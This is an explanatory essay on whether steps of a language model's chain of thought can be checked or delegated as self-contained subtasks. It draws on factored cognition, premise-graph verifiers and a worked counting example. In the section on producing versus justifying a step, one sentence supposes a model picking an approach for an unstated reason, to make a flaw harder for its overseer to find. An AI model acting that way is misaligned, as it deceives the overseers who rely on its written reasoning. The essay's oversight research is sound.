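# Why segments of a chain of thought are not self-contained subtasks

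## What a subtask is and what a segment of reasoning is

Factored cognition is a way of tackling hard problems in which many workers, human or machine, each answer one small question without seeing the larger problem. A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer, and each line can depend on everything above it. People describe both as breaking a problem into steps, but whether the steps of a chain of thought could also be handed out to separate workers depends on what exactly a subtask and a segment of reasoning are.

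### Factored cognition

The usual picture of a subtask comes from *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a non-profit that looked for ways to use machine learning for careful reasoning. In fifteen minutes with a computer, you could answer questions by looking things up, doing calculations and weighing a few considerations. You could not do much with a question from a field of physics you had never heard of, because fifteen minutes would not be enough to learn what the question means. Now suppose that during those fifteen minutes you can delegate up to 100 tasks to assistants. Each assistant is a copy of you and also has only fifteen minutes, but works so fast that you get the answer as soon as you send the question. Each assistant also has 100 assistants of its own, and so on down, so the second layer has 10,000 workers and the third a million. Ought asks what such an arrangement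 could do and which tasks, if any, it could not.

Each question in this tree is a node. The worker at a node receives the text of one question, sometimes with a pointer to a document that is too long to paste in. The worker does not see the question one level up or the questions given to neighbouring nodes. Within a time limit, the worker can take notes, send out sub-questions and read the answers, then returns an answer to whoever asked and leaves. Nobody stays long enough to understand the whole problem privately, so everything the workers have figured out has to be in the tree's questions, answers and notes, where an overseer could read it.

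How people write the questions therefore matters a great deal. Factored-cognition researchers call a subtask self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing the wider task. For example, a person could solve a self-contained part of a hard physics problem without having seen the problem, or even knowing that it is about physics. Ordinary teamwork almost never meets this standard, since colleagues generally know what their project is for.

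*DeFT-RAG* (2026), a system that answers questions requiring several lookups, uses a more mechanical version of the same idea. It counts a sub-question as self-contained if every entity in it is named, or described in a way that a searcher can use without looking anything else up first, and if no other sub-question has to be answered before it. Suppose someone wants to know which country a film's director comes from. "Who directed this film?", with the film's title filled in, is self-contained. "Which country does that person come from?" is not self-contained until the first question has been answered and the director's name replaces "that person". The order of the questions may therefore matter, even though each one is self-contained once its entities are filled in.

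AI oversight researchers care about this because weaker judges, such as hurried people or smaller models, could supervise stronger reasoners if they could check small parts of the reasoning separately. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer similarly says that people can supervise a language model's reasoning more easily when its steps are explicit.

### How a model writes a trace

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought, or trace, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made these models popular. According to *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025), the model produces one continuous text in which it revisits, backtracks and refines, and developers often train it by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as a reward for matching the known answer to a maths problem.

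The model writes this text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) gives the standard formula:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the whole response of $m$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and all earlier tokens. The formula has no symbol for a reasoning step. A special marker separates the thinking from the final answer, and the answer's tokens are conditional on the thinking too.

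"Everything earlier in view" needs two qualifications. First, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, the tokens of a trace take up room in the context window, the limited text a model can process at once, and the system discards them between the steps of a conversation. A model answering a follow-up question may therefore no longer have its earlier trace in view. Second, a token that could draw on all the earlier text may draw on very little of it, and experiments are needed to determine how much.

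The formula does suggest why traces read the way they do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that on hard enough tasks, models built on the transformer design must use the chain of thought as working memory, a store of intermediate results for later computation. Text that serves as memory can afford to be terse. Take a small counting question: how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both? A model might write:

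1. "33 multiples of 3, 20 of 5."
2. "Both: 15, 30, 45, 60, 75, 90, so 6."
3. "That gives 47."
4. "But that isn't what's asked, take it off again."
5. "So 41."

The reasoning is correct. Adding 33 and 20 gives 53, which counts the six multiples of 15 twice. Subtracting 6 gives 47, the number of integers divisible by 3 or 5 or both. The question excludes the multiples of 15, so subtracting 6 again gives the answer, 41. The written steps include very little of this explanation. Step 3 does not show a subtraction, and step 4 does not include the number 6.

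In a factored version, the worker at the top would ask "How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3?", then ask the same for 5 and for 15, and get back 33, 20 and 6. The worker who counted multiples of 3 would not know that 5 was involved. The worker at the top would then have to see that the total is 33 + 20 − 2 × 6, and could send out that calculation as another question. No worker could send out "take it off again", because the assistant who received it would not know what to do.

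### Where the cuts come from

A reader added the numbers 1 to 5 to the example. A segment is any stretch of text that someone cuts out of a trace, and a step is the smallest segment that makes one claim or one move, such as a calculation, a plan or a correction. The definition of a step leaves some room for interpretation. A strict reader would split step 1 into two claims, one about 3 and one about 5, and might separate the complaint in step 4 ("that isn't what's asked") from the instruction that follows it.

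Researchers have divided chains of thought into steps by cutting at every token or sentence, cutting at paragraph breaks, prompting the model to write special markers as it goes, or asking a model to divide the text. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the literature has no agreed definition of a reasoning step. It treats the text between two occurrences of a delimiter as a step, and uses line breaks as the delimiter because most recent work does. With this method, an average trace from one 14-billion-parameter model had about 14 steps on the simple word problems of the GSM8K benchmark. On problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, it had about 469 steps, averaging some 28 tokens each.

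Line breaks are a crude guide to where steps begin and end. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) argues that splitting on them can cut a sentence that runs over several lines into incomplete steps, and can lump together distinct steps that share a line. It instead uses a language model to place step markers between fragments of the finished text. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a method in which several models look for defects in a trace, avoids segmenting with a model because the cuts change from one run to the next and the model may alter the text while copying it. It splits the text wherever sentence-ending punctuation is followed by a blank line. A model that only classifies boundaries would not alter the text, because it never rewrites anything. The prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) also guards against alteration by requiring that the pieces join up into exactly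 the original text. The instability is harder to remove because it comes from the lack of a definition. *StepWiser* (2025) has perhaps the most considered rules, under which each chunk serves a single purpose and a new chunk begins when the focus shifts, but someone still has to judge what the purpose is.

The cuts between segments are not arbitrary. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared human annotators with a program that looks for words such as "therefore", for numbering and for the ends of sentences. Across 350 traces, the number of steps agreed to within one in 91.1% of cases, and the boundaries matched with an F1 score of 0.87. (F1 combines the share of the program's boundaries that the humans also drew with the share of the human boundaries that the program found; 1 would be a perfect match.) The comparison doesn't measure how far two people would agree with each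 other, but it does show that traces have boundaries that different readers can find. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, similarly describes chain of thought as an implicit decomposition, in which the model never explicitly identifies its subproblems but its steps still reflect a structure in the problem.

Segments would differ from nodes even if their boundaries were clear, because a node's boundary limits what the worker can see. Putting more or less into the question moves that boundary and may change how the worker reasons. Models do insert paragraph breaks themselves, but a model can still see the text before a break when it writes the next token. If a reader divides a finished trace into segments, moving the cuts doesn't change how the model wrote it.

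Outsiders often can't divide a model's chain of thought into segments because they can't see it. Belkhiter's team worked only with open models because closed ones, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, gave users summaries of their thinking instead of the raw text. A step taken from such a summary is not a segment of the original reasoning.

### Understanding, solving and checking

Someone who reads only step 4, "But that isn't what's asked, take it off again," cannot tell what "that" is, what was asked, what "it" is, or what to take it off. The word "again" also implies that it has already been taken off once. Linguists would call these presuppositions, information that a sentence presents as already given. *Presupposition* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a word like "this" requires "something salient to refer to". Adding step 3 makes it clear that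 "that" is 47, but the nearest candidate for "it" is also 47, which would leave zero. The right candidate, 6, is one line further up, and the first subtraction, which "again" refers to, is nowhere in the text.

Step 5, "So 41", is even harder to assess. The reader does not know what there are 41 of, whether 41 is the final answer or an intermediate result, or what it is supposed to follow from, and so cannot judge whether the step is wrong.

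Calling steps 4 and 5 "not self-contained" could mean that a stranger can't understand them, can't solve them, or can't check them.

Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, count a sentence as standing alone if a reader can interpret it with no preceding text and it then has the same truth conditions as it had in its original place. Their example comes from an article about Croatia at the football World Cup, in which one sentence gives "their best result thus far" as a place in the 2018 final and adds that France beat them 4-2. To make that sentence stand alone, an editor has to replace "their" with the name of the team and add "in the FIFA World Cup". In their sample from Wikipedia, only about 30% of sentences stood alone as written, over 60% did after small edits of this sort, and roughly a tenth could not be made to stand alone this way. Wikipedia is an easy case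 because its contributors write for strangers, but even there Choi and colleagues found that articles on medical and mathematical concepts were harder, because they rely on background knowledge and earlier paragraphs. A reasoning trace also relies on both, and it is not written for strangers.

A reader can understand a statement without being able to check it. The repaired Croatia sentence is clear to anyone, but checking it requires a record of World Cup results. A reader can also check a step without knowing its purpose, as when somebody who has never heard of an eigenvalue checks the line $x^2 + x + 1 = (x + \tfrac{1}{2})^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}$ in a proof about eigenvalues. Similarly, anyone can confirm the line "47 − 6 = 41" in the counting example, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether 6 was the right number to subtract.

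Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. A powerful computer can fail to find the two prime factors of a very long number, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. The hope that weaker judges could supervise stronger reasoners relies on such differences in difficulty.

Solving a step as a separate question can also leave its reasoning unchecked. Step 5, rewritten by the Wikipedia editors' method, becomes "41 integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both." Someone who hasn't seen the trace can turn this sentence back into a question, count, and get 41, but that confirms only the number. If the trace had begun with 34 multiples of 3 and 19 of 5, both wrong, the total would still have been 53 and the answer still 41. The rewriting also removes the word "So". Choi's annotators delete connectives such as "So" and "therefore" because they make no sense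 out of context, which is reasonable for an encyclopedia. In a trace, however, "So" marks the claim that 41 follows from what came before, and someone checking the step would want to test that claim.

Only the opening question in the example meets all three criteria, since a stranger can understand it, solve it, and check a proposed answer to it. Step 2 comes closest among the steps. A reader who guesses that "both" means divisible by 3 and by 5 can check that each of the six numbers qualifies. But that reader can't tell whether the list is complete, because the next number would be 105 and step 2 does not include the limit of 100.

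## The argument that segments are not subtasks

Most steps in the counting example fail at least one of those tests, but one small example can't show whether the cause is terse wording or the way models write traces. The argument that it is the way models write traces has no canonical statement. Researchers who study the insides of models, people who build checkers for written reasoning, and sceptics of factored cognition have each made part of it. Put together, the parts give four premises:

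1. A model writes each step with the question and all its earlier steps in view, so any of that text may shape the step.
2. The model never writes down some of what shapes the step.
3. A node has a stated question, and its answer is right or wrong relative to that question.
4. A segment has no stated question, so someone who sees only the segment has no definite standard to judge it by.

If all four hold, a segment is not a subtask. You could not give it to a separate worker to solve or to a separate checker to grade.

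### Support for the premises

The first premise follows from the formula for writing one token at a time. Grouping the tokens of each step gives

$$s_i \sim p(s_i \mid q, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

where $q$ is the question, $s_i$ is step $i$, and $\sim$ means that the model draws the step at random from the distribution on the right. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, a study of which sentences in a trace matter most, give this dependence on all earlier text as the reason that long traces are hard to take apart. The premise says only that earlier text *may* shape a step. Some of it seems to do very little, since Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which 30% to 60% of some open models' thinking steps had "minimal causal impact" on their answers.

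Segments would still depend on earlier context even if the model wrote explicit questions into its trace. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compares two ways of breaking a question into sub-questions. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes the sub-questions and their answers in one go, with the original question in its context. In factored decomposition, it answers each sub-question in a new context, which makes it harder to use information from the original question without saying so. The answers in a chain-of-thought decomposition may therefore rely on information that their sub-questions don't contain.

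The second premise concerns computation inside the model that doesn't appear in the text. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) illustrates it with a trace about whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. The trace gives the sum as 2 + 3 = 23 and then concludes "6 > 5, so yes". The 5 can't have come from the written sum, so the model would have to have computed it elsewhere.

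The other two premises compare a node with a segment. Suppose a worker returns 47. That is right if the question was how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 or both, and wrong if the question ended "but not both". A checker who has the question can tell which. Step 3 of the example, "That gives 47", could answer either question, so a checker can't tell from the step alone whether it is correct.

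The usual training gives a model little reason to write down the question each step answers. Ought distinguishes process-based systems, in which people supervise the reasoning steps directly, from outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final results. A reasoning model rewarded for matching a known answer is close to the outcome-based end. Its reward doesn't depend on whether a reader could tell what each step was supposed to answer.

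### What a segment takes from its surroundings

The counting example relies on its surroundings in at least five ways:

| What the segment takes | Where it happens in the example |
|---|---|
| What its words refer to | "Both" in step 2 means divisible by 3 and by 5. "That" and "it" in step 4 mean 47 and 6. |
| The current goal | Step 4 depends on the words "but not both" in the question. |
| Results already reached | Step 3 uses 33, 20 and 6. Step 5 uses 47 and 6. |
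| Abandoned attempts | Step 5 replaces the 47 of step 3, which the model has given up as its answer. |
| Unstated background knowledge | Step 3 is correct only because adding 33 and 20 counts the multiples of 15 twice. No step mentions this. |

An editor could fix the references and copy in the earlier results fairly easily. Abandoned attempts are harder to handle, because a checker has to know what the earlier lines contain and which of them the model has withdrawn. Someone who read steps 3 and 5 without step 4 would find two totals, 47 and 41, and might conclude that the trace contradicts itself. In a trace of several hundred steps, the model may drop an approach without announcing it, so it may be unclear whether "suppose n is even" still applies fifty lines later.

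Background knowledge is missing even from the complete trace. *VeriCoT* (2025), a system that checks traces with formal logic, often finds that a step doesn't follow from the statements before it. The step may rely on a detail of the problem, a supporting document, or common sense such as "a father is a parent". VeriCoT then uses a language model to propose the missing premises and discards any that contradict what it has already established. Someone checking step 3 would also have to supply the double count.

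Even with all five supplied, some steps could not be marked true or false, because they make no claim. "Take it off again", for example, is an instruction. Bogdan and colleagues took 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model working on ten hard maths problems and sorted the sentences into eight functions, including stating a plan and managing uncertainty, which covers expressing confusion and backtracking. The sample was small, and a language model assigned the labels. The researchers then had the model replace a sentence with one that meant something else and continue to an answer. Replacing a plan or an expression of uncertainty consistently changed the distribution of answers more than replacing a recalled fact or a calculation did. A checker who looked only at claims would therefore miss much of what affects the answer.

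*ReasoningFlow* (2025), a scheme for mapping traces as networks, makes a similar distinction. It uses one kind of link between a plan and the steps that carry it out, other links for reasoning, and a separate label for reflections that neither support nor refute anything. The distinction isn't always clear, because a doubt or reversal can include a claim. For example, the first half of step 4, "that isn't what's asked", is true or false once you know the question and that "that" refers to 47.

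Plans can also be good or bad, even though they can't be true or false. Subtracting 6 again is a good plan if the question excludes the multiples of 15 and a bad one if it doesn't. In a factored tree, a worker's plan is the set of sub-questions it sends out, and you can also judge those only by looking at the question the worker was trying to answer. In the tree, however, that question is always written down.

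### The case from intuition

The strongest support for the idea that some reasoning never reaches the page comes from intuition. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known example in April 2020 on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. People would give the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan a very difficult problem, and he would answer immediately. When they asked how, he said that he had asked himself what the answer should be, seen that it should be a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on), and then asked himself which one. Shah said this "does not sound very decomposable".

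He was discussing the factored cognition hypothesis, which says that any task we care about can be split repeatedly into easier tasks until each takes a person a day or perhaps a few minutes. If some steps of a trace are like Ramanujan's, a worker given everything written before such a step might still be unable to produce it.

Shah did not think the example was decisive. He suggested that a large enough tree might try a vast number of possibilities, or might find intuitions that work in practice and rely on them. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher on the same episode, objected that you can't solve a maths problem by searching through exponentially many options. The trees they had in mind are too big to run, so developers would train a model to approximate the tree's output, and the model would need a shortcut through the search. Shah replied that if a flash of intuition can solve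 a problem, a more efficient method must exist, but he wasn't sure training would find it. Shlegeris put the chance of factored cognition "basically working out" at 30% to 50%. Shah said that after a day's thought his own estimate might be anywhere from 20% to 80%. These were offhand estimates, but both researchers took the idea seriously and were far from sure of it.

Other sceptics accept that mathematicians can verify most of Ramanujan's results by explicit steps, but question whether a tree of explicit questions could *find* such results, given that no mathematician since has reasoned as he did. One reply is that if an AI theorem-prover thought like Ramanujan, the workers in the tree would not need to share its intuitions. They could study the prover, work out how and why its method works, and then use the method themselves. That seems possible, but understanding an opaque process may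 take far more work than running it, particularly if the workers first have to develop new theory to explain why it succeeds.

A task can be hard to divide into subtasks even if it doesn't require genius. In an earlier Future of Life Institute episode, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, Shah described a harder version of Ought's physics puzzle. People who don't know differential geometry have to solve the last problem in a textbook on it, with ten minutes each, far too little time to read the book. A student would normally spend months working through examples until some of the moves became automatic.

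Some writers on factored cognition call such automatic moves primitives, operations that a mind performs in one go and whose workings the thinker can't inspect. Most adults have one for 7 × 6. They can prove that the answer is 42 by adding six sevens, but that isn't how they got it. On this view all thinking rests on primitives, and we only talk about intuition when the thinker can't explain the result afterwards. Ramanujan had some unusually powerful primitives, probably because of a great deal of earlier work. When G. H. Hardy mentioned a taxi numbered 1729, Ramanujan told him that it was the smallest number expressible as a sum of two cubes in two different ways. Bruce Berndt, who spent decades proving the results in Ramanujan's notebooks, believes that Ramanujan had recorded this before he came to Cambridge.

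### Producing a step and justifying it

The continued-fraction story also shows how little of this matters for checking. The problem was a magazine puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. The numbers of all the houses on one side of a certain house add up to the same total as the numbers on the other side. Which house is it? If it is number $x$ on a street of $n$ houses, the condition simplifies to $x^2 = n(n+1)/2$, which is the same as

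$$(2n+1)^2 - 8x^2 = 1$$

This is a Pell equation, and its solutions come from the continued fraction of a square root. A mathematician with years of work on continued fractions could plausibly see the connection at once. But someone who has never heard of a continued fraction can check the answer, which is house 204 on a street of 288. The numbers from 1 to 203 add up to 20,706, and so do the numbers from 205 to 288.

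The first premise describes how a model produces a step. Whether the step is justified is a separate question, which depends on what the step claims and on a limited number of other statements. *LogicTrack* (2026) checks a model's steps with a logic solver as the model writes them. The model generates each step from the problem and all its earlier steps, but the solver tests the step's conclusion only against the relevant facts and earlier conclusions, plus any background knowledge the step relies on. When the model writes "So 41", its context contains the question and four earlier steps. The 41 is justified if 47 of the integers are divisible by 3 or 5 or both, 6 of them are divisible by both, and the question excludes those 6, regardless of how the model found the 47.

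A model writing step 400 of a competition problem has 399 earlier steps in view, but may need only two or three of them to justify the next line. The first premise therefore doesn't show that checking a step requires the whole trace, but it does mean that someone has to look for the earlier lines that matter, because the step's position doesn't identify them. Some steps have no such lines, and *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which uses a model to find the smallest set of premises for each step, does so only for steps it considers verifiable.

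Some purposes do require knowing how a step came about. An overseer might suspect that a model chose an approach for a reason it didn't write down, such as to make a flaw harder to find. Finding a valid justification for every line wouldn't rule this out, because a model can write true, well-supported lines for bad reasons.

### What nodes and segments have in common

Nodes also rely on unwritten reasoning, so it distinguishes them from segments less than it might seem. Shah described a node's answer as computed from the answers to its sub-questions "plus a short bit of human reasoning". The worker doesn't write that reasoning down, and often couldn't. For example, a worker given 33, 20 and 6 may see that the total is 33 + 20 − 2 × 6 without knowing how the formula came to mind. If unwritten reasoning stopped something from being a subtask, nodes wouldn't be subtasks either.

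The narrower contrast is that you can give a node's question to another worker. If two workers count the multiples of 3 in the same range and get 33 and 34, you know at least one is wrong without knowing how either of them thinks. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, particularly when the workers are copies of one another and likely to make the same mistakes.

The closest equivalent for a trace is to rewind the model to the start of a sentence and let it write on from there, which Bogdan and colleagues did 100 times for each sentence. But the "question" they put to the model was the whole of the preceding text, and the new sentence might not be about the same thing. If the model first wrote "33 multiples of 3" and on the second attempt writes "let's start with the multiples of 15", the two sentences don't disagree, so comparing them doesn't show whether either is right. The researchers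 could compare the final answers because the trace as a whole has a stated question.

The fourth premise is too strong for steps that make a complete claim, such as the line of algebra from the eigenvalue proof. Such a claim is true or false regardless of who asks or why, though a checker still couldn't tell whether the trace needed it. The premise holds for steps that make an incomplete claim, such as "So 41", or no claim.

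A segment can contain a real subproblem and its solution even if the question is never stated. People also divide problems this way when they think alone. Someone who works out 16 × 23 in their head will probably get 320 from 16 × 20, then 48 from 16 × 3, and add them to get 368. They have set themselves three smaller problems without phrasing any of them as a question. Similarly, steps 1 to 3 of the counting example together give 47, the correct answer to "How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 or both?", although that question appears nowhere in the trace. An attentive reader may be able to work out what the unstated question was.

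Not every stretch of thinking is a subproblem in this sense. One suggested test is whether the rest of the work needs only a short result from it. An hour of general thinking about a chess position is hard to summarise, whereas the finding that a particular move loses the queen fits in a sentence. Length is only a rough guide, since it would still be sensible to have two workers each return an enormous table that a third combines mechanically. In the counting example, the model needs both the 47 and the 6 to continue after step 3, even though a cut there seems natural because the part before it produces a single number. A worker asked only for the total would have returned 47, and someone would have had to count the multiples of 15 again.

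If lone thinkers also divide problems, a trace differs from a tree mostly in how often the division can change. A model can set itself a small problem, solve it, and let the result change what it does next, hundreds of times in one trace. It changes course this way at step 4, as soon as it has both 47 and the words "but not both" in its context. A worker in a tree can also change course after reading an answer, but only as often as the time limit allows, and has to write out whatever the next assistant needs to know. Critics of factored cognition suspect that most of the difficulty of a hard problem lies in finding the next useful question, and that this depends on everything learned so far.

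Shah answered that workers can delegate this too, by asking something like "What are the important things to think about when being a CEO?" That works well at the start, but halfway through, the question has to become "What should I think about next, given all of this?", and "all of this" may be nearly as long as the trace. Someone who divides a finished trace avoids this problem because they can see how the reasoning turned out and split it where little has to pass from one part to the next.

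## The view that a step and its premises can be checked alone

Three statements are enough to justify the line "So 41" in the counting example, so a checker could read only those. Several research groups have built checkers on this idea since 2023. They claim that most steps depend on only a few earlier steps, and that a model judges a step more accurately when given only those.

### Steps that cite their premises

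*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) begins by testing whether GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, could tell if a whole chain of thought contained a mistake. For each of six sets of problems, the test used 50 sound chains and 50 flawed ones. The model accepted 97% of the sound chains but spotted only 7% of the flawed ones, so it was right about half the time.

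Ling's team suspected that irrelevant earlier statements were distracting the model, and designed a format called Natural Program to remove them. The model first lists and numbers the facts in the question. It then numbers each reasoning step and cites the earlier items that step uses. To check a step, a model sees only that step and the text of the items it cites, and answers yes or no. A chain passes if all its steps pass.

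This raised overall accuracy from 52% to 69%, and from 50% to 84% on the GSM8K word problems. That comparison changed both the format and the method of checking, so a second experiment kept the format and the step-by-step checking fixed and varied only what the checker saw. Accuracy was 57% when the checker saw all the earlier statements and 69% when it saw only the cited premises. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The share of sound chains that passed rose from 66% to 85%, while the share of flawed chains that failed rose only from 48% to 54%. The checker's prompt also contained one worked example. Without it, the premises-only check was 53% accurate, so the example helped at least as much as limiting the checker to the cited premises.

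The method also failed in ways that newer models would not necessarily fix. In one problem, 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly worked out 0.46 inches for April but cited only the fact about April, so the checker rejected the step. The checker can therefore reject sound reasoning because of a wrong citation.

In another problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and her parents give her 27 and then 19 more pennies. How many pennies does she have? The answer is 63, but the model converted the quarters to pennies and started from 267. This step follows from what Melanie had if "pennies" means an amount of money. Only the rest of the question shows that it means coins, and the checker accepted the step.

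The method brought no improvement on a task that requires joining the last letters of several words. Ling and colleagues think this is because each step depends on all the steps before it. A proof that ends "so we have covered every case" poses the same difficulty, because the checker needs the list of cases and the result of each one.

### Steps that rest on facts about the world

Some steps have no premises in the trace. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a benchmark for reasoning checkers made from 1,002 chains of thought that three models wrote in answer to general questions. Of its 3,360 steps, 1,979 are attribution steps, which state a fact that someone should look up, and 1,250 are logic steps, which draw a conclusion from earlier steps.

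The annotators compared attribution steps with paragraphs from Wikipedia, without considering the rest of the chain's logic. For logic steps, they looked at the question and the preceding steps, and assumed that all the stated facts were true. One chain gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion counts as logically correct.

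More than half of the steps in REVEAL therefore needed no earlier step to support them. Some still needed earlier steps to make sense, so the researchers used a model from Choi's team to replace pronouns with names before searching Wikipedia. The chains were also short, averaging 3.4 steps, and the questions depended heavily on facts. A long trace about a maths problem would contain many more logic steps.

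Automatic checkers did worse on logic steps, which have premises, than on attribution steps. The best macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict) was 78 for logic steps and 88 for deciding whether a paragraph supported an attribution step. On whole chains, combining the verdicts on separate steps beat asking for a single verdict. The score of PaLM 2, the strongest model at this, rose from 62 to 76. But its logic check was given all the previous steps, so this result supports checking one step at a time but doesn't show that a checker should see less.

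### What counts as a premise

Ling's method needs a model that writes in a special format. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, instead start with an ordinary chain and attach premises to each step afterwards. They define the premises $\mathcal{P}_i$ of a step $s_i$ as a set of earlier steps that meets two conditions:

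$$\text{Verifiability:}\quad \mathcal{F}(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i) = 1$$

$$\text{Minimality:}\quad \mathcal{F}(s_i \mid \mathcal{P}_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \quad \text{for every } s_j \in \mathcal{P}_i$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is 1 if the statements after the bar are enough to verify the step, and 0 if they aren't. Together, the conditions require that the premises be sufficient, and that removing any one of them makes them insufficient. In practice the question counts as "step 0" and can be a premise, as can general mathematical principles. Later work uses much the same definition. *ReasoningFlow* describes premise sets as complete and minimal, and states explicitly that a complete set should also let a checker recognise a wrong step. For example, the wrong step "So 42" would have the same premises as the correct step "So 41", because those premises show that "So 42" is wrong. *Reasoning in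 Two Dimensions* (2026) has a model map the steps of a trace, with the instruction to list only dependencies without which a step can't be derived.

The conditions don't specify how much work the checker may do. A skilled mathematician could verify "So 41" from the question alone, by counting. Strictly, then, the 47 and the 6 would not be premises, and checking the step would be as hard as solving the problem. The definition makes sense only if "verify" means something like "verify with one short inference". Mukherjee's prompts avoid this problem by asking which earlier steps the new step "directly relies on", which leaves some room for judgement.

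Mukherjee's team tried two ways of finding a step's premises. In the aggregative method, a model reads the question, all the earlier steps and the new step, and lists the premises in one reply. In the dyadic method, the model looks at one earlier step at a time and decides whether it is a premise of the new one. This takes a separate query for every pair of steps. Belkhiter's team found that traces on AIME problems average 469 steps, and a trace of that length would need about 110,000 queries.

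The dyadic method was also less accurate. On GSM8K chains with correct answers, GPT-4o's recall (the share of true premises it found) rose from 94% to 99%, but its precision (the share of its chosen premises that were true) fell from 89% to 75%. The method tended to include premises of premises. In the counting example, it might link "So 41" to the 33 and 20 in step 1, though "So 41" uses them only through the 47.

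With the aggregative method, the larger models found about 90% or more of the premises on all four datasets. Mukherjee and colleagues prioritize recall because a missing premise can make a step impossible to check, while an extra one does not. This reasoning isn't quite right, as the treatment of inherited errors shows.

### The premise graph of the example

Drawing an arrow from each premise to the steps that rely on it turns a chain into a graph. The counting example gives:

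```
question                    →  step 1  (33 and 20)
question                    →  step 2  (6)
step 1, step 2              →  step 3  (47)
question, step 3            →  step 4  (47 isn't what's asked)
question, step 2, step 3    →  step 5  (41)
```

The graph includes the claim in step 4 but not the instruction, and nothing else in the graph depends on that claim. Yet step 4 is the sentence in which the model changes course, and in Bogdan's experiments, replacing sentences of this kind often changed a model's answers.

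The example also supports the view that steps need few predecessors, since none needs more than the question and two earlier steps. Mukherjee's chains were similar, averaging 7.3 steps and 11.3 links to premises, or about one and a half premises per step.

### How one mistake spreads

Suppose the model overlooks 90 in step 2. It would then count 5 multiples of both 3 and 5, get 33 + 20 − 5 = 48 in step 3, and answer 43. Each step after the mistake follows correctly from the earlier ones, so someone who checked "So 43" against its premises (48, 5 and "but not both") would have to approve it.

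Mukherjee and colleagues deal with this by separating native errors, where the step itself is at fault, from accumulation errors, where the step is valid but at least one of its premises is wrong. A native error can be a mathematical error, such as a miscalculation, or a logical inconsistency, where the step doesn't follow from its premises. The procedure has three stages:

1. For each step, a model finds the premises.
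2. A model looks at the step alone for miscalculations, then at the step with the question and its premises to see whether it follows. The prompt tells the model to assume that the premises are correct. If the step fails either check, it is a native error.
3. A program goes through the graph. If a step passed both checks but one of its premises is wrong, the program relabels it as an accumulation error.

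By definition, a step counts as correct only if its premises are correct too, so the label passes down from one step to the next. The example becomes:

| Step | What the model writes | Does it follow from its premises? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 multiples of 3, 20 of 5 | Yes | Correct |
| 2 | Both: 15, 30, 45, 60, 75, so 5 | No, 90 is missing | Native error |
| 3 | That gives 48 | Yes | Accumulation error |
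| 4 | But that isn't what's asked | Yes | Accumulation error |
| 5 | So 43 | Yes | Accumulation error |

Step 2 contains no miscalculation, since the list does have five numbers. Only the second check, which includes the question, could catch the error, and only if the checker looked for multiples missing from the step.

Step 4 is true but still gets an error label, because 48 isn't what the question asks for either. So an accumulation error can be a true statement that depends on an earlier error. Another example would be a model reaching the correct 47 from wrong counts of 34 and 19.

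Other researchers avoid labelling these steps. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards everything after the first mistake because it treats the correctness of later steps as undefined. In REVEAL, logical correctness is also undefined for logic steps that follow a faulty one. The premise graph keeps more information, such as the fact that step 1 doesn't depend on the missing 90, so a person repairing the solution wouldn't need to recheck it.

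The graph helps less when the reasoning is nearly linear. In Mukherjee's chains, the longest line of dependent steps averaged 6 out of about 7, so most of them were close to a straight line. A mistake in such a chain spoils almost every later step, so discarding them all loses little. The graph should be more useful in long traces, where the model tries several approaches and some may not depend on the mistake.

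### How well the method works

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built PERL, a dataset of 607 chains. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote solutions to problems from four maths datasets, including GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. In the dataset, 203 chains had correct answers and 214 had wrong ones. The other 190 were correct chains that GPT-4o altered by inserting a mistake and changing the following steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, then labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with the premise labels in 4 and the error labels in 5.

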